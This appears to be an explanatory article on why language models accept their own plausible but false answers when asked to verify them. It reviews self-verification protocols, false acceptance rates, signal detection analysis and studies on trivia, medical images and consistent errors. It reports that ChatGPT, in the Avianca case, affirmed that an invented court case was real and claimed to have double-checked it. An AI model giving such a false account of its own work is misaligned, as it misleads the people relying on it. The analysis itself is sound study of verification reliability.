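# Why language models accept their own plausible but false answers

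## What does it mean for a model to accept its own false answer?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can produce an answer to a question, and it can also produce a verdict on whether a given answer is correct. Developers therefore often have a model check its own work. They ask it a question, ask the same model whether its answer is correct, and keep the answer only if the reply is yes. Researchers call this self-verification when the model has no reference answer or outside tool to help it. The check fails when the model produces a false answer and then approves it.

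In 2023, a federal court in New York dealt with a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for legal research in a suit against the airline Avianca. The chatbot's output included a 2019 appeals decision, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, that did not exist. When the lawyer asked whether Varghese was a real case, ChatGPT answered yes and repeated the full citation, according to the transcript reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Asked for its source, it apologised for the confusion, claimed to have double-checked, and said he could find the decision on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It also said the other cases it had provided were real. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, imposed a $5,000 sanction. He called the legal analysis in the invented opinion "gibberish", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

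The episode is of little use as a measurement. It is a single case, so it gives no rate, and it took place in a running chat, where the chatbot generated each reply from text that included its own earlier answers and the lawyer's evident doubts. Experiments on self-verification reduce the exchange to a question, an answer and a verdict, and repeat it thousands of times.

### Answering and judging with the same weights

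A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a large set of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. To write an answer, the model converts the text so far into vectors, passes them through a fixed stack of layers, and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Gutiérrez (2026) explains in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* that this happens once per token and doesn't change the weights. Only the rule that picks a token from the probabilities resembles a decision, and no step compares the text with the world.

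A model judges an answer the same way it writes one, by using the same weights to assign probabilities to the next token. When it judges, the input contains the question, the finished answer and an instruction to say whether the answer is correct, and the next token may be "Y" or "N". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models typically have no explicit way to tell tokens they wrote from tokens a third party supplied.

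The verdict may still do more than repeat the answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) first consider a model that always picks its most probable token. If its verdict were only a readout of those probabilities, the model would never have a basis for rejecting an answer, because it always chooses the one they favour. But once the answer is complete, the model can draw on all of it at once at later positions in the text. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recalling a name and recognising that a suggested name is wrong.

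Researchers tested the idea on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, by reading its internal activations at the line break directly after the answer, before any instruction to verify. A score computed from that position correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the later yes-or-no verdict, but at only 0.21 with the probability the model had given its answer. When they blanked out the content of the answer, the model lost nearly all of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the line-break position alone, at a middle layer, brought back about 74% of that ability. Disabling only that position did no harm, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same signal. So when the model checks its answer, it has some information that it did not use to produce the answer, but that information still has to come from the same stored knowledge.

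### The generate-then-check protocol

Most experiments follow the same procedure. The experimenter gives the model, acting as generator, a question with a known answer and records its response as the candidate. In a new context that contains none of the earlier exchange, the experimenter gives the model, now acting as verifier, the question and the unchanged candidate and asks for a verdict on whether the candidate is correct. The experimenter then scores the candidate against a reference answer that the model is never shown, to determine whether the verdict was right.

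Kumaran and colleagues ran this test on 7,227 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Gemma gave a short answer, usually of one to three tokens, with no reasoning. A new prompt then showed it the question and the words "Your answer:" followed by what it had written, and told it to verify the answer and reply with only Y or N. Keeping the answer fixed ensures that Gemma judges that answer and not one it has silently improved. Starting a new context removes the conversational pressures of the Avianca transcript, where a "no" would have contradicted what the chatbot had already said.

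Comparing answers with a reference can also introduce errors. Kumaran and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, make this comparison, and its judgments agreed with exact text matching on 93.2% of first answers. The disagreements can matter because a grader may mark a correct but oddly worded answer as wrong. If the model being tested then approves that answer, the experiment wrongly counts this as approval of a false answer. Puzzles avoid this problem because a grader can check answers directly against the rules. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) did this for Sudoku, where a stored solution might have been only one of several valid ones.

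### Forms a check can take

The cheapest check reads a probability and generates no text at all. The prompt ends where the next token should be "True" or "False", and the experimenter looks up how much probability the model puts on each. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probability of the common single-token spellings of "True" (with a leading space, in capitals and so on), does the same for "False", and takes the share:

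confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

An answer is accepted or rejected by comparing this number with a cut-off, often one half. A stricter cut-off rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. The wording of the prompt matters too, at least for small models. Phalod tested five open models of at most 8 billion parameters and measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the figure was 0.620 when the prompt framed the task as an audit and 0.548 under the default wording. The probabilities from the original answering step, which require no extra computation, gave 0.611.

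Alternatively, the verifier can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Lu and colleagues had their verifiers reason step by step and then put "correct" or "incorrect" in a box, a format that earlier work had found more stable than multiple choice. This takes far more computation than a one-letter reply, but it lets the model write out an actual check, such as redoing a sum or substituting a value into an equation.

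A check can also be a selection. In best-of-N, the generator produces several candidates and the verifier's scores determine which one is kept. One candidate is kept even when all of them are wrong, so approval is relative and a false answer can be accepted with a low score. In rejection sampling, the generator produces answers until the verifier accepts one; Lu and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts and kept the last one if none passed. Kadavath and colleagues combined comparison with single-answer judgment by showing the model five of its own samples and then asking about one of them. This clearly improved its judgments on short-answer tasks but helped less on long ones such as writing code.

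### Four outcomes and two rates

If the check gives a yes or no answer, each candidate falls into one of four groups. The counts in the table come from the example below.

| | Verdict: correct | Verdict: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is right** | Right answer accepted (588) | Right answer rejected (12) |
| **Candidate is wrong** | Wrong answer accepted (272) | Wrong answer rejected (128) |

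Two rates summarise the table. The true acceptance rate, T, is the share of right candidates that the verifier calls correct. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of *wrong* candidates that it calls correct. Each rate's denominator is the total of its own row, so neither depends directly on how many answers were right. Papers also report F as the false positive rate, the false alarm rate, or one minus the true negative rate. Gutiérrez, however, uses "false positive" for the opposite error, where a critic flags a valid claim as wrong.

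Someone who uses the accepted answers wants to know a third number, the share of them that are right. This is the precision of the accepted answers. If the generator's accuracy is a, then

precision = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

The numerator counts right answers that pass and the denominator counts everything that passes. Lu and colleagues subtract the generator's unaided accuracy to obtain what they call verifier gain:

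verifier gain = precision − a

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 60% of them are right. Let the verifier accept 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, the rates that Kumaran and colleagues measured for Gemma on trivia. It accepts 588 of the 600 right answers and 272 of the 400 wrong ones, 860 in all. Of those 860, 588 are right, or 68%. The check has lifted accuracy from 60% to 68%, a gain of 8 points, and 272 false answers now carry the verifier's approval. (Gemma's own accuracy on those questions was 75.5%, at which the same two rates give a precision of about 82% and a gain of about 6 points.)

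The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = a / (1 − a) × T / F

The check multiplies an answer's odds of being right by T/F, which in the example raises them from 1.5 to about 2.2. A verifier that approves everything, or approves at random, has T = F and leaves the odds unchanged. Since T is already close to its maximum in the example, nearly all further improvement has to come from lowering F. Raising T from 0.98 to 1 would bring precision to 69%, while halving F to 0.34 would bring it to 81%.

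The overall accuracy of the verdicts hides this. In the example, 716 of the 1,000 verdicts are right, but approving every answer would have made 600 of them right. On an easier set of questions, where the generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that approved everything would score 90% without rejecting any false answers. For this reason, Lu and colleagues advise against judging a verifier by its accuracy.

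They also tested whether verifier gain predicts the real gain from resampling, by running rejection sampling on all 144 pairings of 12 models as generator and verifier. The predicted gain tracked the real one more closely with ten attempts than with three, as one would expect, since verifier gain describes the limit of endless resampling. However, verifier gain is averaged over a pool of questions, and even when the average is high, another attempt cannot help on a question to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

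### Why checking looked easier than solving

It is reasonable to hope that self-verification works, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding a number x for which x³ + 2x = 33 takes a method or some luck, but checking that x = 3 works takes only the arithmetic 27 + 6 = 33. Solving a Sudoku may require long chains of trial and error, while checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. Lu and colleagues note that the computing time for Sudoku-type puzzles grows exponentially with size when solving but only polynomially when checking. If models share this advantage, a model that often fails to find the right answer might still recognize that its answer is wrong.

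The argument holds only if there is an easy way to check an answer and the verifier uses it. For some tasks, such as recalling an obscure fact, checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Even when an easy check exists, a model that replies with a single letter may not carry it out.

Early evidence nevertheless supported the hope, and most of the optimism goes back to a July 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, small by present standards, on trivia, sentence completion, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. After sampling an answer, they asked the model whether it was true or false and recorded the probability the model assigned to "True". Answers that scored above one half were far more likely to be right than answers in general. This margin, which is the same measure as verifier gain,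 widened as the models grew. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models were improving faster at evaluating answers than at producing them, which fits the intuition that "verification is often easier than generation".

Kadavath and colleagues reported substantial caveats. The well-calibrated results came from prompts with up to twenty worked examples. Without any, the probability of "True" was typically near 50% and so not very informative. Models tended to rate their own samples as more plausible, and models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Nearly all the experiments used models straight from pretraining, before the further training that turns them into assistants, and they warned that some of their methods might work less well after that training. Later work did not confirm the trend. Across 21 models with such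 further training, Lu and colleagues found that self-verification brought smaller gains than checking by any other model, and that more accurate solvers gained no more from it than weaker ones.

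## How often do models accept their own wrong answers?

The 68% false acceptance rate in the worked example comes from one model, Gemma 3 27B, answering trivia questions. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the test with 3,500 TriviaQA questions on Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba. Qwen answered 58.5% of them correctly, compared with Gemma's 75.5%. It then confirmed 95.0% of its right answers and 50.4% of its wrong ones, so the less accurate model accepted a smaller share of its errors.

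### Wrong answers about medical images

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of measurements in *Verification Mirage*. They tested six open-weight vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five datasets of questions about medical images. Each model had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The questions included which organ a scan shows, which side a finding is on, and how many findings there are.

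The test used the usual generate-then-check procedure and showed the image at both steps. The verifier had to reply CORRECT or INCORRECT, then give a confidence score and a brief explanation. A separate text-only model compared each answer with the reference answer without seeing the verdict. A human expert repeated this comparison on 100 answers and agreed with the text-only model on 98.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the verifiers accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. The average for a single model ran from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. In 27 of the 30 combinations, the share of wrong answers accepted was larger than the share of right answers rejected. (The paper's averages by dataset run from 68% to 76% and imply an overall mean nearer 73%, so the headline figure is good to within a couple of points.)

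A model's verdict that an answer is correct can be weak evidence, because the model may also accept a conflicting answer. In one of the smaller experiments, Jin and colleagues tested this with Phi-4, which had the lowest false acceptance rate of the six models. They took 255 cases in which Phi-4 had accepted one answer but had given a different one when asked the question afresh. They then asked it to check the different answer, with the same image and question. Phi-4 accepted that answer too in 187 cases (73%). In the 68 cases where one answer was a plain yes and the other a plain no, it accepted both 63 times.

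Medical images may be an especially bad case. Jin and colleagues also tested five of the models on samples from general-image benchmarks, and found false acceptance 22 to 34 percentage points lower than on medical ones. In both settings, the wrong answers were the models' own. But the benchmarks differ in more than subject, probably including how hard the questions are, and they treat the gap as a reason to study medical images, not as proof that medicine causes it. Still, the gap makes 71% a poor estimate of false acceptance for photographs of everyday scenes.

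Two features of these experiments limit how far the rates generalize. The models are open-weight and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the figures do not describe the largest commercial systems of 2026. The models in both designs also gave their verdict first. Gemma and Qwen replied with a single letter, and the medical verifiers wrote their explanation after the verdict, too late for the explanation to affect it. A model that works through the problem before giving a verdict may do better.

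### Sensitivity and criterion

A verifier can accept many wrong answers because it cannot distinguish them from right ones, or because it accepts most doubtful answers even though it distinguishes right from wrong fairly well. Kumaran and colleagues separate these two causes with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments.

In the theory, the verifier gives each candidate answer an internal score for how right it looks and accepts it if the score is above a cut-off. The scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of the same width, with the curve for wrong answers lower on the scale. Because the curves overlap, any cut-off lets through some wrong answers or rejects some right ones, and usually both.

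Two numbers describe such a verifier. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from the true acceptance rate T and the false acceptance rate F:

d′ = z(T) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(T) + z(F)]

Here z turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A verifier with d′ = 0 accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a negative one means the verifier is biased towards accepting answers.

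For Gemma, z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.68) is about 0.47, which gives d′ ≈ 1.6 and c ≈ −1.3. Kumaran and colleagues report 1.67 and −1.34, which correspond to a false acceptance rate of 69%. They also report that Gemma detected 30.8% of its errors, so the true rate is probably closer to 69% than 68%.

A sensitivity of 1.67 is respectable. It means that a randomly chosen right answer should score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time. With a neutral cut-off, a verifier with this sensitivity would accept 80% of right answers and only 20% of wrong ones. Gemma's cut-off is below the peak of the scores for wrong answers, so Gemma accepts even a typical wrong answer. The information needed to reject many of these answers is present, but much of it is lost in the yes-or-no verdict.

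Some lean towards yes is reasonable, since most of Gemma's answers were right. The same theory gives the criterion that produces the most correct verdicts when a share a of the answers is right:

c = ln((1 − a)/a) / d′

With a = 0.755 and d′ = 1.67, the best value for Gemma is about −0.67, and its measured lean is twice as large. For Qwen, the best value is about −0.2, and the measured value was −0.83. So the higher frequency of right answers explains part of the lean in both models, but far from all of it.

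A model's tendency to confirm its own answers can also vary with the type of question. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma pairs of sentences from MNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They then had Gemma check its answers, using the same prompt structure throughout. Gemma confirmed nearly every answer on the "follows" and "contradicts" cases. On the 3,395 neutral cases, it confirmed only 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones, with a criterion slightly on the strict side of zero.

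The table shows these results alongside those for the medical verifiers, whose rates are averages over five datasets. Jin and colleagues report false acceptance and balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected). The other values for their six models are calculated from these averages, so they are approximate.

| Model and task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
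|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 98% | 68% | 1.67 | −1.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trivia | 95% | 50% | 1.63 | −0.83 |
| Gemma 3 27B, neutral sentence pairs | 55% | 34% | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, medical images | 64% | 46% | 0.45 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, medical images | 70% | 56% | 0.37 | −0.35 |
| Lingshu-7B, medical images | 80% | 67% | 0.42 | −0.64 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, medical images | 83% | 77% | 0.21 | −0.85 |
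| Gemma-4-E4B, medical images | 93% | 87% | 0.38 | −1.31 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, medical images | 97% | 92% | 0.52 | −1.66 |

Phi-4 and HuatuoGPT-Vision have nearly the same sensitivity (ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones), but Phi-4 accepts 46% of its wrong answers and HuatuoGPT-Vision accepts 92%. Almost all of that difference comes from how readily each model accepts its answers, whether right or wrong. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepts practically everything, while Phi-4 rejects more of its wrong answers but also more than a third of its right ones.

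Trivia and medical images are also different problems, despite similar false-acceptance rates of 68% and 71%. On trivia, a stricter cut-off would remove many of the false acceptances but also reject a moderate number of right answers. On medical images, it would help much less. With a neutral cut-off, MedGemma would accept about 54% of its right answers and 46% of its wrong ones, which is close to chance. A verifier like that needs better evidence about the answer before changing its cut-off can help.

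The criterion can change even when the model's cut-off doesn't, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint can move. Kumaran and colleagues also showed Gemma wrong answers written by GPT-4o. When these were completely unrelated to the question, the criterion rose from −1.14 to −0.14. They conclude that Gemma's lean towards accepting answers reflects the difficulty of the judgment and is not a fixed habit of saying yes. But Gemma still accepted at least 97% of right answers in every condition, and a fixed cut-off would produce much the same numbers if the wrong answers became easier to spot.

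### What the share of correct verdicts conceals

On trivia, the models' rates imply that about 82% of Gemma's verdicts were right, compared with about 76% of Qwen's. But Gemma accepts more of its wrong answers than Qwen does, and checking raises the accuracy of the answers it accepts by only about 6 points, compared with about 14 for Qwen.

Gemma has a high share of correct verdicts because it had more right answers to approve. The medical verifiers had fewer, with 41% right in a sample of 6,000 of their first answers. Over the whole study, 51.5% of their verdicts were correct. Their false acceptance rate is only about 3 points higher than Gemma's, but their share of correct verdicts is some 30 points lower.

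A developer who tunes a verifier for the most correct verdicts can make it too lenient. If Gemma's cut-off moved to the neutral position, false acceptance would fall from 69% to about 20%, but the share of correct verdicts would also fall, from 82% to 80%, because the verifier would reject a fifth of the right answers. The cut-off that makes the most verdicts correct (about 84% of them) would still accept 44% of the wrong answers. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a false acceptance does compared with rejecting a right answer. In medicine, Jin and colleagues consider false acceptance the more dangerous error because it endorses a wrong finding.

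Balanced accuracy gives correct and wrong answers equal weight however many there are of each, so a verifier gains no advantage from an easy question set. It is about 65% for Gemma on trivia, 72% for Qwen, and 55% on average for the medical verifiers. A verifier would score 50% by either approving everything or rejecting everything, so the measure doesn't show whether a verifier more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones.

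### When checking overturned right answers

Some early studies of self-checking found nearly the opposite problem, where models gave up correct answers. These studies usually asked the model to revise its answer, not to judge whether it was correct.

In *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models*, Krishna (2023) had gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, an OpenAI model released in June 2023, answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In the same conversation, Krishna then told the model to evaluate the facts behind its answer, adjust the answer if it was not entirely accurate, and keep it if there were no errors. Krishna repeated this instruction up to seven times.

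In the first round, about 45% of answers changed from right to wrong, and about 15% changed from wrong to right. One question, based on a false premise, was why Canada is part of the UK. The model first chose the correct option, that Canada is independent. When instructed to check, it apologised and switched to the option that Canada is part of the UK, though its explanation still described Canada as independent. It returned to the right answer in the next round, then chose another wrong one in the round after that. Krishna calls this "self-doubt".

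The best-known paper of this kind is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang and colleagues. It studies what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to fix its errors without outside feedback. According to Kumaran and colleagues' summary, the models failed to correct their reasoning errors under the prompt Huang and colleagues used, and their accuracy could even fall. Other researchers later found a similar drop after prompting models with "are you sure, think again".

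These results measure how well models revise their answers, so they need not conflict with a strong lean towards yes. A revision can fail even when the model has correctly detected an error, because it still has to find a better answer. It can also do harm if the instruction to reconsider leads the model to change a right answer. In Krishna's first round, more than half of the outcomes changed, compared with 37% when he picked the answers at random. This suggests that the model was responding more to the instruction than to any error it had found.

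Kumaran and colleagues separated judging an answer from correcting it. They first collected Gemma's one-letter verdict on its answer, then showed it the question, its answer and its verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer to be. Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, and Qwen's from 58.5% to 63.2%. Gemma's tendency to confirm its answers helped, because it had confirmed 98% of its right answers and almost never changed an answer it had confirmed, so it lost few right answers. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, and roughly a third of the replacements for wrong answers were right.

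Gemma also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just confirmed, so a "yes" in this format doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its answer when asked a different question about it.

The 2023 and 2026 experiments used different models, questions and formats, so comparing them cannot show that any one of these caused the difference in results. But the two kinds of failure are compatible. If a verifier only partly separates right answers from wrong ones, moving its cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A lenient check keeps right answers along with many wrong ones, while a check that pushes the model to change its answers loses right ones.

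### How the wording of the check matters

In principle, the wording of a prompt can move the cut-off without improving the judgment at all. The instruction is part of the text from which the model calculates the probabilities of "yes" and "no". As a simplification, one can write

log-odds of "yes" = evidence about this answer + offset from the prompt

If a new wording changes only the offset, every answer's score shifts by the same amount. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers rise or fall together, but the order of the answers by score and the sensitivity, d′, stay the same. If the wording changes the first term, for instance by leading the model to attend to a different part of the question, sensitivity changes too.

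Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They collected answers from ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three benchmarks of 960 questions each. They asked each model whether its own answer was correct, varying only the language of that instruction (English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Hindi). In every language, they measured the probability the model gave to the English word "True" against "False".

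The language of the instruction hardly affected how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the averages for the six languages were within 0.02 of one another on every benchmark. The calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of answers that were right, differed by up to 0.04. French instructions gave the smallest error on all three benchmarks, and Korean or Chinese ones the largest. Scores for individual answers could vary much more. One correct answer in French received a probability of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, but less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. With a cut-off of 0.5, the language of the instruction would have decided whether the model accepted this answer.

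A shifting offset would produce roughly that pattern. But Yeom and colleagues report calibration, not acceptance rates, and a change in calibration does not show how many answers crossed the cut-off or in which direction.

Prompt wording can also affect sensitivity, at least in small models. Phalod compared a plain prompt with an audit prompt and found this effect on TruthfulQA for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the difference on TruthfulQA was negligible, at 0.667 against 0.665 on the same scale. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, each of the five models ranked answers almost equally well with either prompt, with differences of at most 0.026.

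Rewording the prompt barely helped in the weakest case, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) on TruthfulQA, which scored 0.363 with the plain prompt and 0.372 with the audit prompt. Both values are below chance, which means that the model's wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its right ones. With such a verifier, a stricter cut-off would discard right answers faster than wrong ones.

Even when the ranking is good, the cut-off can also be hard to adjust because the probabilities are so extreme. In 1,000 of Gemma's trivia checks, the log-probability of "Y" exceeded that of "N" by 14.2 on average, or odds of more than a million to one. Raising the required probability from 50% to 90% requires odds of only nine to one. To make such a verifier stricter, a developer would have to set the cut-off on the log-odds, using questions with known answers to find where right and wrong answers begin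 to separate.

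## Which false answers get past the check?

A false acceptance rate averages over very different kinds of error. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, Gemma leaned less towards yes when the wrong answers had nothing to do with the question. So whether a false answer passes depends partly on how noticeable its error is. A verifier can easily reject a date given in reply to a "who" question, but it has much less evidence of error in a widely believed falsehood or a solution that leaves out one case.

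### Common misconceptions

Many people believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and the claim appears in a great deal of text. A model that learns by imitating text can learn such a claim the same way it learns true ones. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures how often models give false answers of this kind. The benchmark has 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics.

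Lin and colleagues tested GPT-2, GPT-3, two open models of similar design (GPT-Neo and GPT-J) and one based on Google's T5. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other language tasks. Lin and colleagues pointed out that this would be expected if the false answers come from the training text, since a model that imitates the text more closely will also reproduce its errors more closely. They suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text would improve truthfulness more than making them bigger.

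These scores are out of date because they predate ChatGPT, and developers now routinely train models further after the imitation stage. The questions have also been public since 2021, so a current model might score high partly because they were in its training data. The benchmark is still useful for describing one kind of error, where the training text itself supports the false answer.

TruthfulQA only measures answers, so it doesn't show how many of the false ones would pass a check. They might pass because a verifier with no outside source can only compare a misconception with what it learned from the same text that contained the misconception, so the two fit well together. Phalod found weak self-check scores on this benchmark, which is consistent with this explanation.

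### Errors the model repeats every time

A model can also consistently give a wrong answer that is not a popular belief. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such an answer a self-consistent error. They record the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable token. If that answer is wrong, they ask the same question 15 more times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The error is self-consistent if all 15 answers mean the same as the first, and inconsistent otherwise. They count two answers as having the same meaning if a language-inference model classifies each as following from the other.

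Requiring all 15 attempts to agree is less strict than it sounds. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability p on each attempt, all 15 agree with probability p¹⁵, which is about 46% for p = 0.95 and about 21% for p = 0.9. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. For a one-token answer with a single rival, this temperature squares the odds, so a wrong answer with an unadjusted probability of only 82% would have an even chance of passing the test. The model's own probabilities therefore still leave a fair amount of doubt about some self-consistent errors.

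Tan and colleagues tested whether four kinds of detector could find these errors:

- The first averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer and treats a low average as a warning.
- The true/false self-check uses the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked about its answer.
- Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.
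- A probe is a small neural network trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activations at the last token of the answer.

They compared each detector's performance on self-consistent and inconsistent errors, using equal numbers of both and the same number of right answers alongside them. They measured performance by AUROC, the same scale as in Phalod's results. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer scores better than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. This chance equals the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which gives AUROC its name. The curve plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the cut-off moves from very strict to very lenient.

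The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detector | SciQ, inconsistent errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| True/false self-check | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
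| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.46 on SciQ, slightly worse than guessing. In its simplest form, it takes the share p of the samples in each group and computes

H = −Σ p ln p

If seven of ten samples mean one thing and three mean another, H is about 0.61. If all ten agree, H is 0, which the detector treats as evidence of a right answer. Self-consistent errors nearly always have an H close to 0, while some right answers have a higher H because the model occasionally gives a different answer. The score can therefore drop below one half. But this result was more or less guaranteed, because Tan and colleagues selected the errors for agreement between samples and then tested a detector that measures disagreement.

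The fall in the true/false self-check's AUROC, from 0.76 to 0.63, is more informative because this check judges a single answer without using the repeated samples. Under the bell-curve model of signal detection theory, those figures correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 for inconsistent errors and 0.45 for self-consistent ones. With a cut-off that keeps 80% of the right answers, the check would accept about 43% of the inconsistent errors and 65% of the self-consistent ones. These acceptance rates are calculated from the AUROC values, not measured directly.

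Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in three other open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In every combination of model and dataset, the self-check scored 0.09 to 0.15 lower on self-consistent errors. The lowest score was 0.53, for Qwen2.5 14B on SciQ, which is hardly better than guessing.

Even the probe did worse on self-consistent errors, although it had labelled examples to learn from and access to the model's activations. A poor cut-off can't explain this, since AUROC covers all cut-offs. The activations for a self-consistent error seem to look more like those for a right answer. The drop tended to be larger when the probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Still, the probe's AUROC of 0.79 is well above what the self-check achieved, so the activations contain some evidence of the error that the model's verdict doesn't reflect.

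Tan and colleagues suggest, without settling the question, that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may cause these errors. If common misconceptions were the main source, different models should share many of the errors, but they share few. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap may be low partly because the Llama model is five times larger and answers more questions correctly. But making models larger generally does little to remove self-consistent errors, so most of them are probably specific to one model rather than common human mistakes.

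### Confident errors on facts the model knows

A model may answer a question correctly every time under one prompt but give a wrong answer with high confidence under another. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) designed a three-step procedure to find such cases.

First, they looked for questions the model knew the answer to. They gave the model three worked examples followed by a question from TriviaQA or Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. They took one greedy answer and five random samples, and kept the question if all six matched the reference answer.

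Next, they asked the question again with a different introduction. In one version, the user is a child who wants help with a big school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test. Alice is smarter, and Bob will try his best to answer. This second version contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Both versions include one worked example. If the greedy answer was now wrong, they counted it as an error on a known fact.

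Finally, they measured the model's certainty in the wrong answer. One of their measures was the probability of its first token. Another was the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and the third was semantic entropy. They chose the cut-off t that gave the smallest value of

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

The count used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, although wrong answers are much rarer in practice. A cut-off based on the natural mix would have been lower and would have classed more of the errors as certain.

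Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts were above the cut-off. When asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally answered hydrogen chloride, which is right. After the child's introduction, it answered hydrogen gas with a probability of 0.98. When asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, Mistral 7B Instruct changed its answer from Scholastic to J.K. Rowling, the book's author, with a probability of 0.99. Both wrong answers are closely related to the right ones.

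Some of the other supposed errors look right. Gemma 2 9B was asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, and Simhi and colleagues counted its answer "species richness" as wrong because the reference was "biodiversity". Species richness is the standard term for that measure. They also marked Molly Parker as wrong for the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but Parker played the role in the 2018 remake. Two of the six examples they print are therefore doubtful. They removed synonyms and near matches, which eliminated between 10% and 45% of the candidate errors, but this kind of filtering doesn't catch different answers that are also true. Such answers are likely to have high certainty, so the true share of confident errors may be lower than reported.

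Another possible objection is that the introductions themselves lead the model to make mistakes. A model that continues a story in which Bob is the weaker student may give a wrong answer because Bob would. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) address this in *HACK* by writing 56 prompts that are more ordinary. Some are modelled on real user requests, and others on standard advice for writing prompts, such as telling the model to rely on verifiable facts and not to speculate. Human raters judged these prompts to be neutral.

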